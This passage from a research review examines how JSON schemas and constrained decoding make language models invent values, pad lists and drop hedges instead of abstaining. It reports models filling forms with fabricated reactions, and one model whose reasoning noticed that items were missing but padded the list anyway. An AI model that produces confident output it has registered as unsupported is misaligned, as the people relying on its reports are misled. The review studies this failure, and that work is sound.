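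The closest follow-up to PhantomFill uses newer open-weight models and real documents. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight models to list items from 558 emails, receipts, job advertisements and other texts. In some conditions, the schema required more items than the document contained. One email contained a single request, for an estimate of how Alan's colleague would divide their working time, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, a sentence that contained no request, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

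Stating a minimum number of list entries in the prompt, without enforcing it, raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%. Enforcing the minimum with constrained decoding raised the share to 90.1%. A minimum had no such effect when the document already contained enough items, so the cause was that the schema required more items than the document contained. Most of the added entries were real text from the document, and nearly half of all the extra entries would have passed a check that each one occurs in the source.

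These results are more encouraging about escape values than Usman's. Barali and Paudel tested models on 105 documents that contained no items of the requested kind. With no minimum number of entries, the models still listed something in 34.9% of outputs. Enforcing a minimum of one entry raised that to 82.4%, and allowing "N/A" as an entry lowered it to 30.0%, slightly below the rate with no minimum. On documents with too few items to meet a minimum of three or five, allowing "N/A" reduced the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%.

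Usman reported that all nine open-weight models ignored the escape value. The two studies are easier to reconcile when the models are separated by size. The smallest models in Barali and Paudel's test, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, barely used "N/A" and still padded 89.6% and 83.0% of their lists. Usman tested the same two models and found that they invented a reaction every time. Barali and Paudel's other six models had between 9 and 32 billion parameters. In PhantomFill, the largest open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, used the escape value most. Barali and Paudel also told models in the prompt to use "N/A" when information was unavailable, which probably helped.

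In one of their exploratory side experiments, letting Qwen3.5-9B reason before answering raised the share of padded lists from 43–47% to 81–83% when a minimum number of items was displayed. A search for key phrases found that the reasoning had mentioned the shortage of items in 88–89% of the padded outputs. The model had apparently registered that the document contained too few items and then filled the list anyway. Nobody read the reasoning by hand, but the experiment suggests that a model can produce an overconfident form without being confident.

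Barali and Paudel tested no closed models, which they call the main gap in their work, so the GPT-5.5 result still lacks a direct replication on the models that companies now use most. Schemas also rarely set a minimum list length above one. In a public collection of 9,542 real-world schemas, 7.7% required at least one entry in a list of text or objects, but only 0.3% required two or more.

Format seems to matter less when the information is available. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (ICML 2026) tested an AI travel agent that presented flights from real search results. Models sometimes corrupted times and dropped rows, about equally often in Markdown (lightly formatted text), a JSON block and a schema enforced by the model's provider. Premise 2 therefore looks strongest where the honest answer is "not known" and the form has no place for it.

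### When a model refuses the form

Haiku's prose refusals were honest, but a program that expects JSON can't read them, so a refusal looks like a crash to the company running the program. Usman calls this problem the "refusal tax" and finds that only GPT-5.5 with the lenient form avoided both invented values and broken output in the main test. On the support tickets, Opus partly avoided the problem by returning valid JSON in its own layout, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. That still breaks the schema, but a programmer can write code to recognise it.

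Programmers often have software send invalid output back to the model with the error message. Barali and Paudel tried this with lists that fell short of the displayed minimum. With Qwen3.5-9B, 10.0% of these lists had too many entries before the retry and 69.0% did afterwards. With Kimi K3, the share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. The error message repeated the minimum, so the models were following instructions. But many of the short lists had been correct, and the retry turned them into wrong lists that passed validation.

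Constrained decoding prevents refusals in prose, because the software blocks every token that would break the schema. Usman tested it on five open-weight models. They invented reactions in 98 to 100% of trials when the schema had no escape value, and in all 200 trials when it had one. None of those 200 outputs used the escape value in the fields for sentiment, themes or a representative reaction. Twelve used it in a less important field, for how controversial the post was, but filled the other fields with invented answers.

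Twelve outputs, nine of them from one model, are weak evidence for Usman's claim that the models noticed the escape value and declined to use it where that would mean giving no answer. The models may simply have found controversy harder to guess than sentiment. The test also leaves out the most interesting cases. All five models had already invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers, so enforcement could hardly raise that rate. The experiment doesn't show what Haiku would have written if the software had blocked its refusals.

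Another precaution is to tell the model not to guess. In an earlier version of the prose task, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. Usman then added the instruction to the strict form for six models. It made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models, which kept inventing reactions. With the instruction, phi-4 stopped inventing them entirely and filled every field with null. Opus avoided inventing reactions with or without it.

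Usman concludes that the schema takes precedence over the instruction, but the evidence is thin. Each model had only ten trials, and the prose baseline came from a differently worded task. Even ten fabrications in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. The PEN-STACK results also count against this conclusion. A "coached" prompt cut the rate of invented values from 98.8% to 0% for Haiku, from 100% to 0% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Super, and from 97.1% to 2.1% for the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. Whether an instruction works probably depends on the model, the instruction's wording and whether the form leaves a way to obey it. A programmer who has tested an instruction only in prose can't assume it will work when the output is JSON.

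### Declining to call a tool

An AI agent often has to choose a tool, meaning an outside program such as a weather service, and sometimes none of the tools fits. A system that always picks one might send a legal question to the weather service. Programmers commonly use constrained decoding to limit the model's answer to names on a fixed list, which raises the question of whether the model will still decline when no tool fits.

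Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this with 200 user requests. Each appeared once with ten tools that included the right one, and once with ten unsuitable tools, where the correct answer was "None". The prompt always told the model to answer "None" if nothing applied. In the free condition, the model had up to 256 tokens to answer and explain. In the short condition, the software stopped it after one line. In the constrained condition, it could write only one of the ten names or the escape value "None". Lee ran three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean.

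| Correctly answered "None" (%) | Free | Short | Constrained | Total change, free to constrained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | −29.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | −26.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | −24.5 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | −8.8 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | +1.5 |

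The models declined correctly less often under the constraint in five of the six cases, and in four of those the drop was too large to attribute to chance. No case showed a clear gain. The short condition matters because constrained decoding both limits which words the model can write and stops it from continuing. With the 0.6B model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered the score by 20.0 points, and limiting the words raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the free and constrained conditions would have shown almost no effect.

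Lee found that, across repeated runs, the constraint turned 698 wrong one-line answers into correct refusals. Of those 698, 545 had contained no readable answer before, and none was a correct decision that the scoring rule had rejected. The constraint had mostly made unreadable output readable, and Lee argues that it didn't improve the models' judgment. The other 153 answers had been readable but wrong, so the constraint did improve some decisions, whatever the reason.

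The unreadable answers may be largely due to the prompt format. Lee sent the prompts as plain text for the model to continue, not in the chat format these models normally receive. In a check on the same requests, the 0.6B model gave no readable answer to 65.2% of the Korean prompts when they were sent as plain text, but to only 1.5% in chat format. A company that uses the chat format would have far less unreadable output to repair.

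The constraint also raised accuracy in all six cases when one of the tools was right, by 30.1 points on average, compared with an average loss of 14.7 points when the right answer was "None". At those averages, it would lower overall accuracy only if more than about two thirds of requests needed no tool. For the 1.7B model in English, that threshold is about 30%. A wrong call may do more damage than a missed one, though, so accuracy alone isn't enough to judge whether the constraint is worthwhile.

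Lee's results add evidence for premise 2 that PhantomFill lacks. The constraint reduced abstention even though the list included an escape value and the models abstained fairly often without the constraint. But "None" here means that no tool fits, which is different from "I don't know". The models are also tiny by current standards, and the effect in English was much smaller for the largest of them. To explain why limiting the available words changes a model's answer, we need some mathematics of how constrained decoding redistributes probability.

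### Null and missing values

A model can leave a value out of a form in more than one way, which complicates counting abstentions. In the field for Gap's operating margin, for example, the model might write null, which explicitly states that it has no value to give, or it might omit the field. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models turn PDF documents into JSON, treats "present", "null" and "missing" as three separate states.

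A researcher who keeps the states apart can distinguish two errors. If the report gives a margin of 4.6% and the model leaves the field out, the error is an omission. If the report gives no margin, so that the correct entry is null, and the model writes 5.9%, the error is a fabrication. Ferguson and colleagues point out that a fabrication puts false information into a company's records, while an omission loses true information. They don't publish separate rates for the two errors, so their benchmark provides a way to count them but doesn't show which is more common.

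An unrelated benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), does the opposite and scores a missing field exactly as it scores a null. This is fair to a model that omits blank fields to save space. But a model that stopped reading halfway through a long document would also get credit for "abstaining" on any blank fields it never reached. *ExtractBench* describes inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure on dense forms, so the pressure to fill a form seems to affect models' answers about business documents as well as posts with no replies.

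Even explicit nulls don't all mean the same thing. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026), a paper on software that extracts sustainability figures from company reports, uses a single "null" count for system failures, bare "NA" or empty replies, JSON objects full of "NA", and refusals in ordinary sentences. A high count might therefore mean that the model is careful or that a server was down.

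On Google's developer forum, a programmer called T_L2 complained in *Make Structured Output not return null fields* that Gemini wrote null in every optional field instead of leaving out the unused ones. The extra nulls use tokens, but they show that the output reached each field. They are weak evidence that the model looked for a value and found none, since a model that writes null by default would produce the same output. A person who sees a null for Gap's operating margin still has to open the report to learn whether the company left the figure out or the model missed it.

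## Why asking for a format changes a model's answer

There are three likely reasons why a model such as GPT-5.5 would decline to answer in prose but invent an answer in a strict form. The decoder, the software that turns a model's probabilities into text, may block the words the model would otherwise use. Developers may have trained the model to treat a request for JSON as a demand for a value. Or the model may be following the conventions of its training data, since people seldom write "probably" in data files. The cause matters because a programmer can change a schema or a decoder's settings but usually can't influence how a company trains its model.

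### What happens when the decoder blocks a word

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding sets the forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 100% again. If $p(t)$ is the model's own probability for a token $t$, and $A$ is the set of tokens that the format allows at that point, each allowed token ends up with the probability

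$$q(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{a \in A} p(a)}$$

Suppose a model must fill in a field for how people reacted to a post, but has no replies to base it on. Assume each possible value is a single token. Without the schema, the model would write "unknown" 60% of the time (an invented figure), but the schema doesn't allow that value. The allowed values have a total probability of 40%, so the decoder divides each value's probability by 0.4 so that they add up to 100%.

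| Value | Model's own probability | After the decoder blocks "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| unknown | 60% | 0% |
| positive | 25% | 62.5% |
| negative | 10% | 25% |
| mixed | 5% | 12.5% |

The probability of "positive" has risen from 25% to 62.5% without any new evidence. It is still two and a half times as likely as "negative", because masking removes the option of not answering but preserves the ratios between the remaining options. If the software always picks the likeliest token, the field will now always contain "positive" instead of "unknown". A developer who displayed the rescaled probability as a confidence score would mislead readers further, because the 62.5% is calculated as if one of the three permitted values had to be right.

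Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, use "feasible mass" to mean the total probability of the allowed tokens. The lower this is, the further masking moves the model from what it would have written. They measure the distortion at each step as the logarithm of one over the feasible mass, and the distortions add up over the answer. A feasible mass of 40% gives about 1.3 bits, while 99% gives almost none. The feasible mass is often lowest at the start, because a chat model would normally begin with a word like "Ok", but JSON has to begin with a brace.

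In one example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put only the final answer in a JSON field. With constrained decoding it wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1 rather than x. When it first wrote a draft in free text, it correctly put 14 in the field.

Masking also works one token at a time, without looking ahead. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) illustrates this with a model that writes three random binary digits under a rule that exactly one must be 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely without the rule, so each should appear a third of the time under it. But the first digit is still 1 half the time, which forces the other two to be 0, so 100 appears half the time and the other two strings a quarter each.

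Even a schema that allows "unknown" can suppress doubt. Suppose the schema in the first example allows it, but the model usually expresses doubt in a sentence. Without the constraint, the model would begin a reply such as "I can't tell from this" 50% of the time and write "unknown" 10% of the time, with the other values as before. The decoder blocks the sentence and doubles the probability of every remaining answer, so "unknown" rises to 20% and "positive" to 50%. The chance that the model admits it can't tell falls from 60% to 20%. This may partly explain why the small models in Lee's tool-calling test usually declined less often under the constraint, even though it permitted "None".

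Masking can also improve answers. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, for a fixed piece of reasoning, constraining the answer generally improves it, because the decoder removes invalid outputs and shifts their probability to valid ones. But when Reddy and colleagues constrained only the final answer of a small reasoning model, its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 51.2%. Whether masking helps depends largely on what counts as invalid. A program can't use a correct sum in broken JSON, so blocking the broken JSON is usually worthwhile. But if a form has no option for "I can't tell", masking blocks that answer too and replaces it with a guess, which is no improvement.

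### The request or the decoder?

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether structured output makes models less accurate. According to Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, the dispute began when Tam and colleagues reported that requiring structured output lowered accuracy on reasoning problems, and Kurt replied that the prompts and parsing were to blame. Two 2026 studies separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it.

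*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026; a different Lee from the tool-calling test) tested six open-weight models on problems in mathematics, science and logic, with answers either in free form or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, a typesetting language. Reddy and colleagues made a similar comparison with six older open-weight models, but used only competition mathematics and JSON.

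| Average accuracy (%) | Free form | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 61.5 | 57.3 | 55.7 |
| Reddy and colleagues | 51.8 | 48.7 | 29.0 |

The two teams draw opposite conclusions. In the first study, asking for the format lowered scores by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by only 1.6 more. In the second, asking lowered scores by about 3 points and enforcement by almost 20.

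Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues found that automatic matching missed correct mathematical answers surrounded by format markup, which exaggerated the loss in accuracy from formatting, so they had another model judge whether answers were equivalent. Reddy and colleagues compared final answers with a reference and may have missed some correct ones. On GSM8K, a set of school problems with plain numbers as answers, five of their six models scored higher when the format was enforced than when it was only requested. That comparison favours enforcement because it counts badly formatted answers as wrong, but it suggests that the 20-point loss isn't typical. Lee and colleagues' study also covers more formats and subjects with newer models, so its estimate is probably the better guide.

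Even so, the decoder can severely reduce the accuracy of particular models. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points. It sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforced JSON caused no such loss, and the older GPT-5-nano performed well with the same XML prompt. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON. If so, the loss came from a mismatch between the decoder and the model's training.

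Asking for a format may lower accuracy by leading models to write less, since they do much of their reasoning in the text they write. Of the structured answers, 71% were shorter than the same model's free-form answers, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct free-form answers were most likely to become wrong when the structured version was much shorter or much longer. At those extremes, more than 40% became wrong. This link between length and accuracy is only a correlation, but the remedy that worked is consistent with the explanation.

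Letting the model answer freely and putting the answer into the format afterwards raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over answering directly in the format. This two-step method brought all six models back to roughly their free-form accuracy or above. Letting a model think in a hidden scratchpad before answering raised accuracy more, by 9.2 points, but it significantly reduced accuracy in 11 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, compared with 2 for the two-step method. Adding examples or a description of the schema to the prompt left most of the accuracy loss.

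Reddy and colleagues also had models write a free draft first, then used constrained decoding for the final version. Across six models and four sets of problems, average accuracy rose to 43.5%, from 32.9% with ordinary constrained decoding. But in the four models they examined for conversion errors, converting the draft preserved a correct answer only 73 to 84% of the time and hardly ever corrected a wrong one. Both teams measured correctness, so their results don't show whether converting a draft preserves its hedges.

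Asking for a format can improve a model's reasoning. On logic puzzles, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano often began its free-form answers with a table and filled it in before working through all the clues, so early mistakes led to more. Answering in JSON with a separate field for reasoning made it work through the clues in order, and it did better. So a table can make a model commit too early even when nobody asked for one.

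The loss of accuracy also seems avoidable. Three closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, were on average slightly more accurate when asked for a format than in free form. Newer models from the same companies may well not lose accuracy either. But all these problems had answers that a model could work out, so the results don't show that these models, when asked for a format, will indicate that they don't have an answer.

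### Valid output with the wrong contents

Enforcing a format can also hide errors. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop, on simple tasks such as two-step arithmetic and tracking who holds an object. Each model answered 1,000 questions in each of several output modes.

| Share of outputs (%) | JSON requested | JSON schema enforced |
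|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Right answer, in any form | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Valid and right | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |

A program that can use only valid output would receive almost as many right answers with the format enforced as without it. But without enforcement, 38.5% of outputs fail the format check, which gives the programmer a reason to look at them, while with enforcement nearly all pass. Among outputs that pass, enforcement lowers the share of right answers from about 20% to 11%, so passing the check is even weaker evidence that an answer is right.

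Enforcement didn't hurt every model. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate, because it had done so badly when Ray requested JSON without enforcing it. Accuracy fell from 39.0% to 23.7% for Qwen2.5-3B, a slightly larger model that Ray tested separately. In a smaller experiment with four models, accuracy was 40.7% when the models solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards, and 26.8% when the schema had room only for the answer.

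Ray tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model as a calendar assistant, asking it to turn 200 requests into JSON that a calendar program could use. The entries were right 91.5% of the time when Ray only requested JSON, but 48.0% of the time when the software enforced the schema, though every output was valid in both cases. One request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. With the schema enforced, the model gave the right date, time, person and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar program would accept that entry and book 180 minutes of Leo's time.

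This drop is puzzlingly large. If a model already writes valid JSON every time, the decoder should have almost nothing to block, so under the masking formula the output should change little. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 had a wrong duration and no other error, which suggests a more specific cause. For example, the decoder may have blocked a field order or spacing style that the validity check would have accepted. The experiment is good evidence that valid output can be wrong in ways a format check can't detect, but weaker evidence that masking in general makes models book the wrong meetings.

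### A narrower range of answers

The effect of training is easier to study when no decoder enforces the format and the questions have no wrong answers. Parikh tested 44 models this way, giving each one 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", four times. In the plain version the model replied with one word, and in the JSON version the prompt asked it to put the word inside a JSON object.

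Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, a measure of its rarity among the other models' answers. If a share $s$ of those answers are the same word, the surprisal is $-\log_2 s$ bits, so an answer found in half of the other models' replies scores 1 bit and one found in a quarter scores 2. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in plain chat to 1.58 in JSON, which is like an answer's share rising from 29% to 33%.

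That change is modest, but it was much larger for some prompts and models. For "Pick a word", the most popular answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% of replies to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the most distinctive models in plain chat, dropped from 2.63 bits to 1.32. Considered individually, only six of the 44 models changed enough to rule out chance, and all six moved towards the common answers.

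The effect also depended on the format. XML reduced surprisal about as much as JSON did, while YAML and CSV, a plain-text format for tables, had no reliable effect across the 31 prompts. Asking for the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh suggests that training is the main cause, because developers train models to write JSON and XML when using tools, whereas models mostly just read YAML and CSV. The conventions of texts written in each format may also contribute. All four data formats made "serendipity" a more common answer to "Pick a word" (65% with YAML), but square brackets left it at 41%. Parikh used only one wording for each format and couldn't inspect how companies had trained their models, so the evidence for the training explanation is indirect.

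Enforcing a schema in the decoder had very little effect beyond that of asking for JSON. On the 36 models whose providers could enforce a schema, surprisal was 1.79 bits in plain chat, 1.56 with a request for JSON and 1.53 with the schema enforced. Lee and colleagues also concluded that most of the change comes from the request, although the two studies measure different things.

Parikh's results show that a request for JSON can change which answer a model gives, but they can't show that it makes the model express less doubt. Less varied answers don't necessarily mean higher confidence, because surprisal compares a model with other models and can fall even if the model is no more certain of its own answer. Repeated answers from the same model were nearly as varied in JSON as in plain chat. There was also no correct answer to be confident about, since "oak" and "willow" are equally good answers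 to "Name a tree".

### Hedging as a habit of genre

The best evidence that hedges can follow the conventions of a text comes from *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* by Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026). They trained a small model from scratch only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. They gave it no further training in how to answer questions or admit ignorance.

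Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model, was 2.39 times as high for 92 invented historical events as for 92 real ones. So the model had some internal signal that could have supported hedging. However, phrases of doubt appeared in only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar kinds of questions, compared with 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones.

Readers would want the opposite. The model probably behaved this way because of etiquette in the old texts, where an official often says "This foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed and confident answer. The model had learned to use the phrase in familiar exchanges of that kind. When someone asked about a modern invention, it had no such pattern to follow, so it made up a fluent answer without hedging.

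The difference between 8.3% and 3.5% is only suggestive, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, but their comparison with other small models is useful. Four English GPT-2 models hedged in roughly 3 to 6% of answers, with no significant difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions. The largest completed a sentence about the population of Mars with "6.6 billion people". Three Japanese models hedged in less than 1% of answers, which the researchers attribute to the impersonal style of Wikipedia. But those models were also trained on general web pages and answered only ten questions each, so the claim that convention alone determines how often a model hedges is too strong.

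Chen and colleagues compared languages, not formats, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to tables and configuration files. If the files a model learned from rarely contain comments such as "not sure about this", a model that imitates them will rarely write one, even when it assigns the value a low probability. Unlike masking, this could happen even in a format that gives plenty of space to express doubt. Current assistants receive much more training in how to respond, which developers could use to teach them to mark doubt in files and tables as well as in prose.

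Some answers hardly depend on the format. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models cases that fixed rules decide, such as a loan application with a credit score of 672 when the minimum is 680. They added either an emotional story or a neutral passage to each case and measured whether the story changed the decision. One test compared JSON with free text in 5,760 runs, of which 5,645 were usable. The format changed the effect of the stories by only about 0.2 percentage points.

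In another test, a direct instruction to approve regardless of the rules shifted decisions by 51 points, so the models weren't insensitive to everything in the prompt. The null result counts against the idea that JSON generally disrupts a model's judgment. It doesn't conflict with PhantomFill, because the loan cases contained all the facts needed for a decision. Chun and Elkins also recorded decisions, not stated confidence, so a model could have sounded less sure in free text without affecting their result.

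## How well a model's stated doubt tracks its errors

Premise 3 is that the doubt missing from structured outputs was informative. Researchers mostly test such claims with two measures of confidence, and a model can do very well on one and badly on the other.

### Two measures of confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. The researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. Each bin has a gap between its average confidence and its share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

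$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% for 60 answers, and 42 of them (70%) are correct. For another 40 answers its stated confidence is 50%, and 20 of them (50%) are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points in the first group and zero in the second. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the 100 answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

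AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties usually counting as half. Suppose a model gives its two right answers scores of 90% and 60%, and its two wrong answers 70% and 30%. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

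Here are two invented models that each get 70 of 100 answers right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "70%" for every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| "99%" for every right answer, "95%" for every wrong one | 0.28 | 1 |

The second model is badly overconfident, but someone who knew how its scores relate to its errors could find every mistake. With some answers marked right or wrong, a programmer could fix its calibration by relabelling 95% as 0%. The first model gives every answer the same score, so no relabelling would make its scores useful for finding errors.

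*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) describes a tool that scores values extracted from invoices. Relabelling the scores cut the ECE from 0.199 to 0.034 but barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.928 to 0.926. Premise 3 depends mainly on AUROC, because it concerns whether doubt helps readers find the errors.

### Hedges in ordinary prose

Researchers have to turn a hedge into a number before they can score it. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers rate how confident thousands of hedged answers sounded, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. They used it to score ten models' answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The models answered under an ordinary prompt, under one that told them to hedge when unsure, and under one that asked for a numerical confidence score.

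| AUROC on SimpleQA | Ordinary prompt | Told to hedge | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mean of all ten models | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The first column matters most for premise 3, since people who switch from prose to a table usually haven't asked for hedges in either. With a score of 0.56, ordinary hedges are very little help in identifying wrong answers. GPT-5-mini is an exception, perhaps because it declined to answer some questions. Tao and colleagues counted a refusal as zero confidence, so a model can score well without hedging any answer if it declines the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

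These scores depend on software to interpret the hedges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) instead asked people to read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimate the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from its token probabilities.

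| AUROC | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had a fairly good internal signal of when they were wrong, but little of it reached readers, perhaps partly because readers respond to the wrong cues. In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A table without an explanation could therefore seem less believable than prose.

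Steyvers and colleagues added hedges to a model's answers and found that readers trusted an answer less if it began "I am not sure" than if it began "I am somewhat sure". They then estimated what would happen if the hedges matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the judgments in which the two happened to match. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could recognise more of the doubtful answers but mostly lacked the knowledge to replace them.

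Premise 3 therefore looks weak for ordinary hedges, because a table can't lose information that the prose didn't contain. The models in these experiments are from 2025 or earlier, though, and newer ones may hedge better. Abstentions are more informative. In PhantomFill, the models had no replies to describe, so every refusal to describe them was correct. When GPT-5.5 stopped abstaining in the strict form, readers lost a reliable warning.

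### Whether the words match the model's own confidence

A model could hedge badly because its confidence is a poor guide to when it is likely to be wrong, or because its wording doesn't reflect that confidence. Researchers call the match between wording and confidence "faithfulness". They commonly estimate confidence by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Faithfulness differs from calibration, since a model that gives the same wrong date every time in words that express certainty is faithful but badly calibrated.

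*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) measured faithfulness, the match between a model's hedges and its confidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Three open-weight models scored 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt, and 0.55 to 0.59 when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty.

The researchers then trained the models on hedged answers. To choose the hedges, they sampled ten answers to each of several thousand questions and measured how far each answer agreed with the others. An answer that agreed with 55 to 70% of the others got the word "likely", one at 40 to 55% got "possible", and so on. The training raised faithfulness to between 0.71 and 0.79 when another model had worked the hedges into the sentences, and it did not require labels showing which answers were correct. Accuracy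 fell by at most 3.6 percentage points in OLMo 2 13B, the only model for which the researchers report it.

Some of the resulting answers are odd. Before training, OLMo 2 answered without hedging that Bruce Beresford directed *Two of Us*. After training, it answered that Bryan Elsley was "unlikely" to be the director. On one set of questions, it labelled more than half of its answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". That doubt may have been justified, since the model got only about 22% of those questions right, but most readers would probably prefer "I don't know" to a name labelled impossible.

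Faithful hedges won't expose an error that a model makes consistently, but they should still be informative because agreement between samples is related to accuracy. Tao and colleagues tested a similar measure on SimpleQA and found an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.82 for the eight models with results. They also trained Qwen3-8B to hedge according to that measure. Under an ordinary prompt, the AUROC of its hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions and from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA. So models can learn to hedge more informatively, and as they do, a table that drops their hedges will lose more information.

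A model's hedges might also contain information that people miss. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% sure, a reader who knew this could interpret the word correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this idea on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over the sentences that contained it, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in other sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset, but by 0.26 on other datasets. A reader who has learned what a model's hedges mean on trivia questions may therefore misread them on medical ones.

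Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but largely because unhedged answers ranked consistently. When Liu and Cohan left those answers out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether a model hedges at all seems to be more informative than which hedge it chooses. If so, a table with a single mark for doubtful entries might preserve most of the useful information in a model's hedges.

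The same word can also imply a different probability when a model uses it than when a person does. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions from earlier psychology research. They used these to score GPT-4o's hedges on school mathematics problems and got an AUROC of 0.41, which means that its wrong answers tended to sound surer than its right ones. They then fitted new values to best predict whether GPT-4o's answers were right, which raised the AUROC to about 0.6. The values below come from science questions.

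| Expression | Value for people | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

By these values, GPT-4o is more likely to be right when it says "I think" than when it says "very likely", which few readers would guess. But the individual values are unreliable. Taken literally, the zero for "likely" means that GPT-4o was never right when it used the word, and "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all have the same fitted value. The training set had only 300 questions per subject, probably too few to estimate the rarer expressions accurately. The low AUROC when the expressions are given the meanings people assign them is better evidence of a mismatch than any single row of the table.

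### Words or numbers

A table has little room for hedges such as "I am fairly sure, but", though it could easily include a column of confidence scores. How well the scores would replace the hedges depends on whether they track a model's errors as closely as its verbal hedges do.

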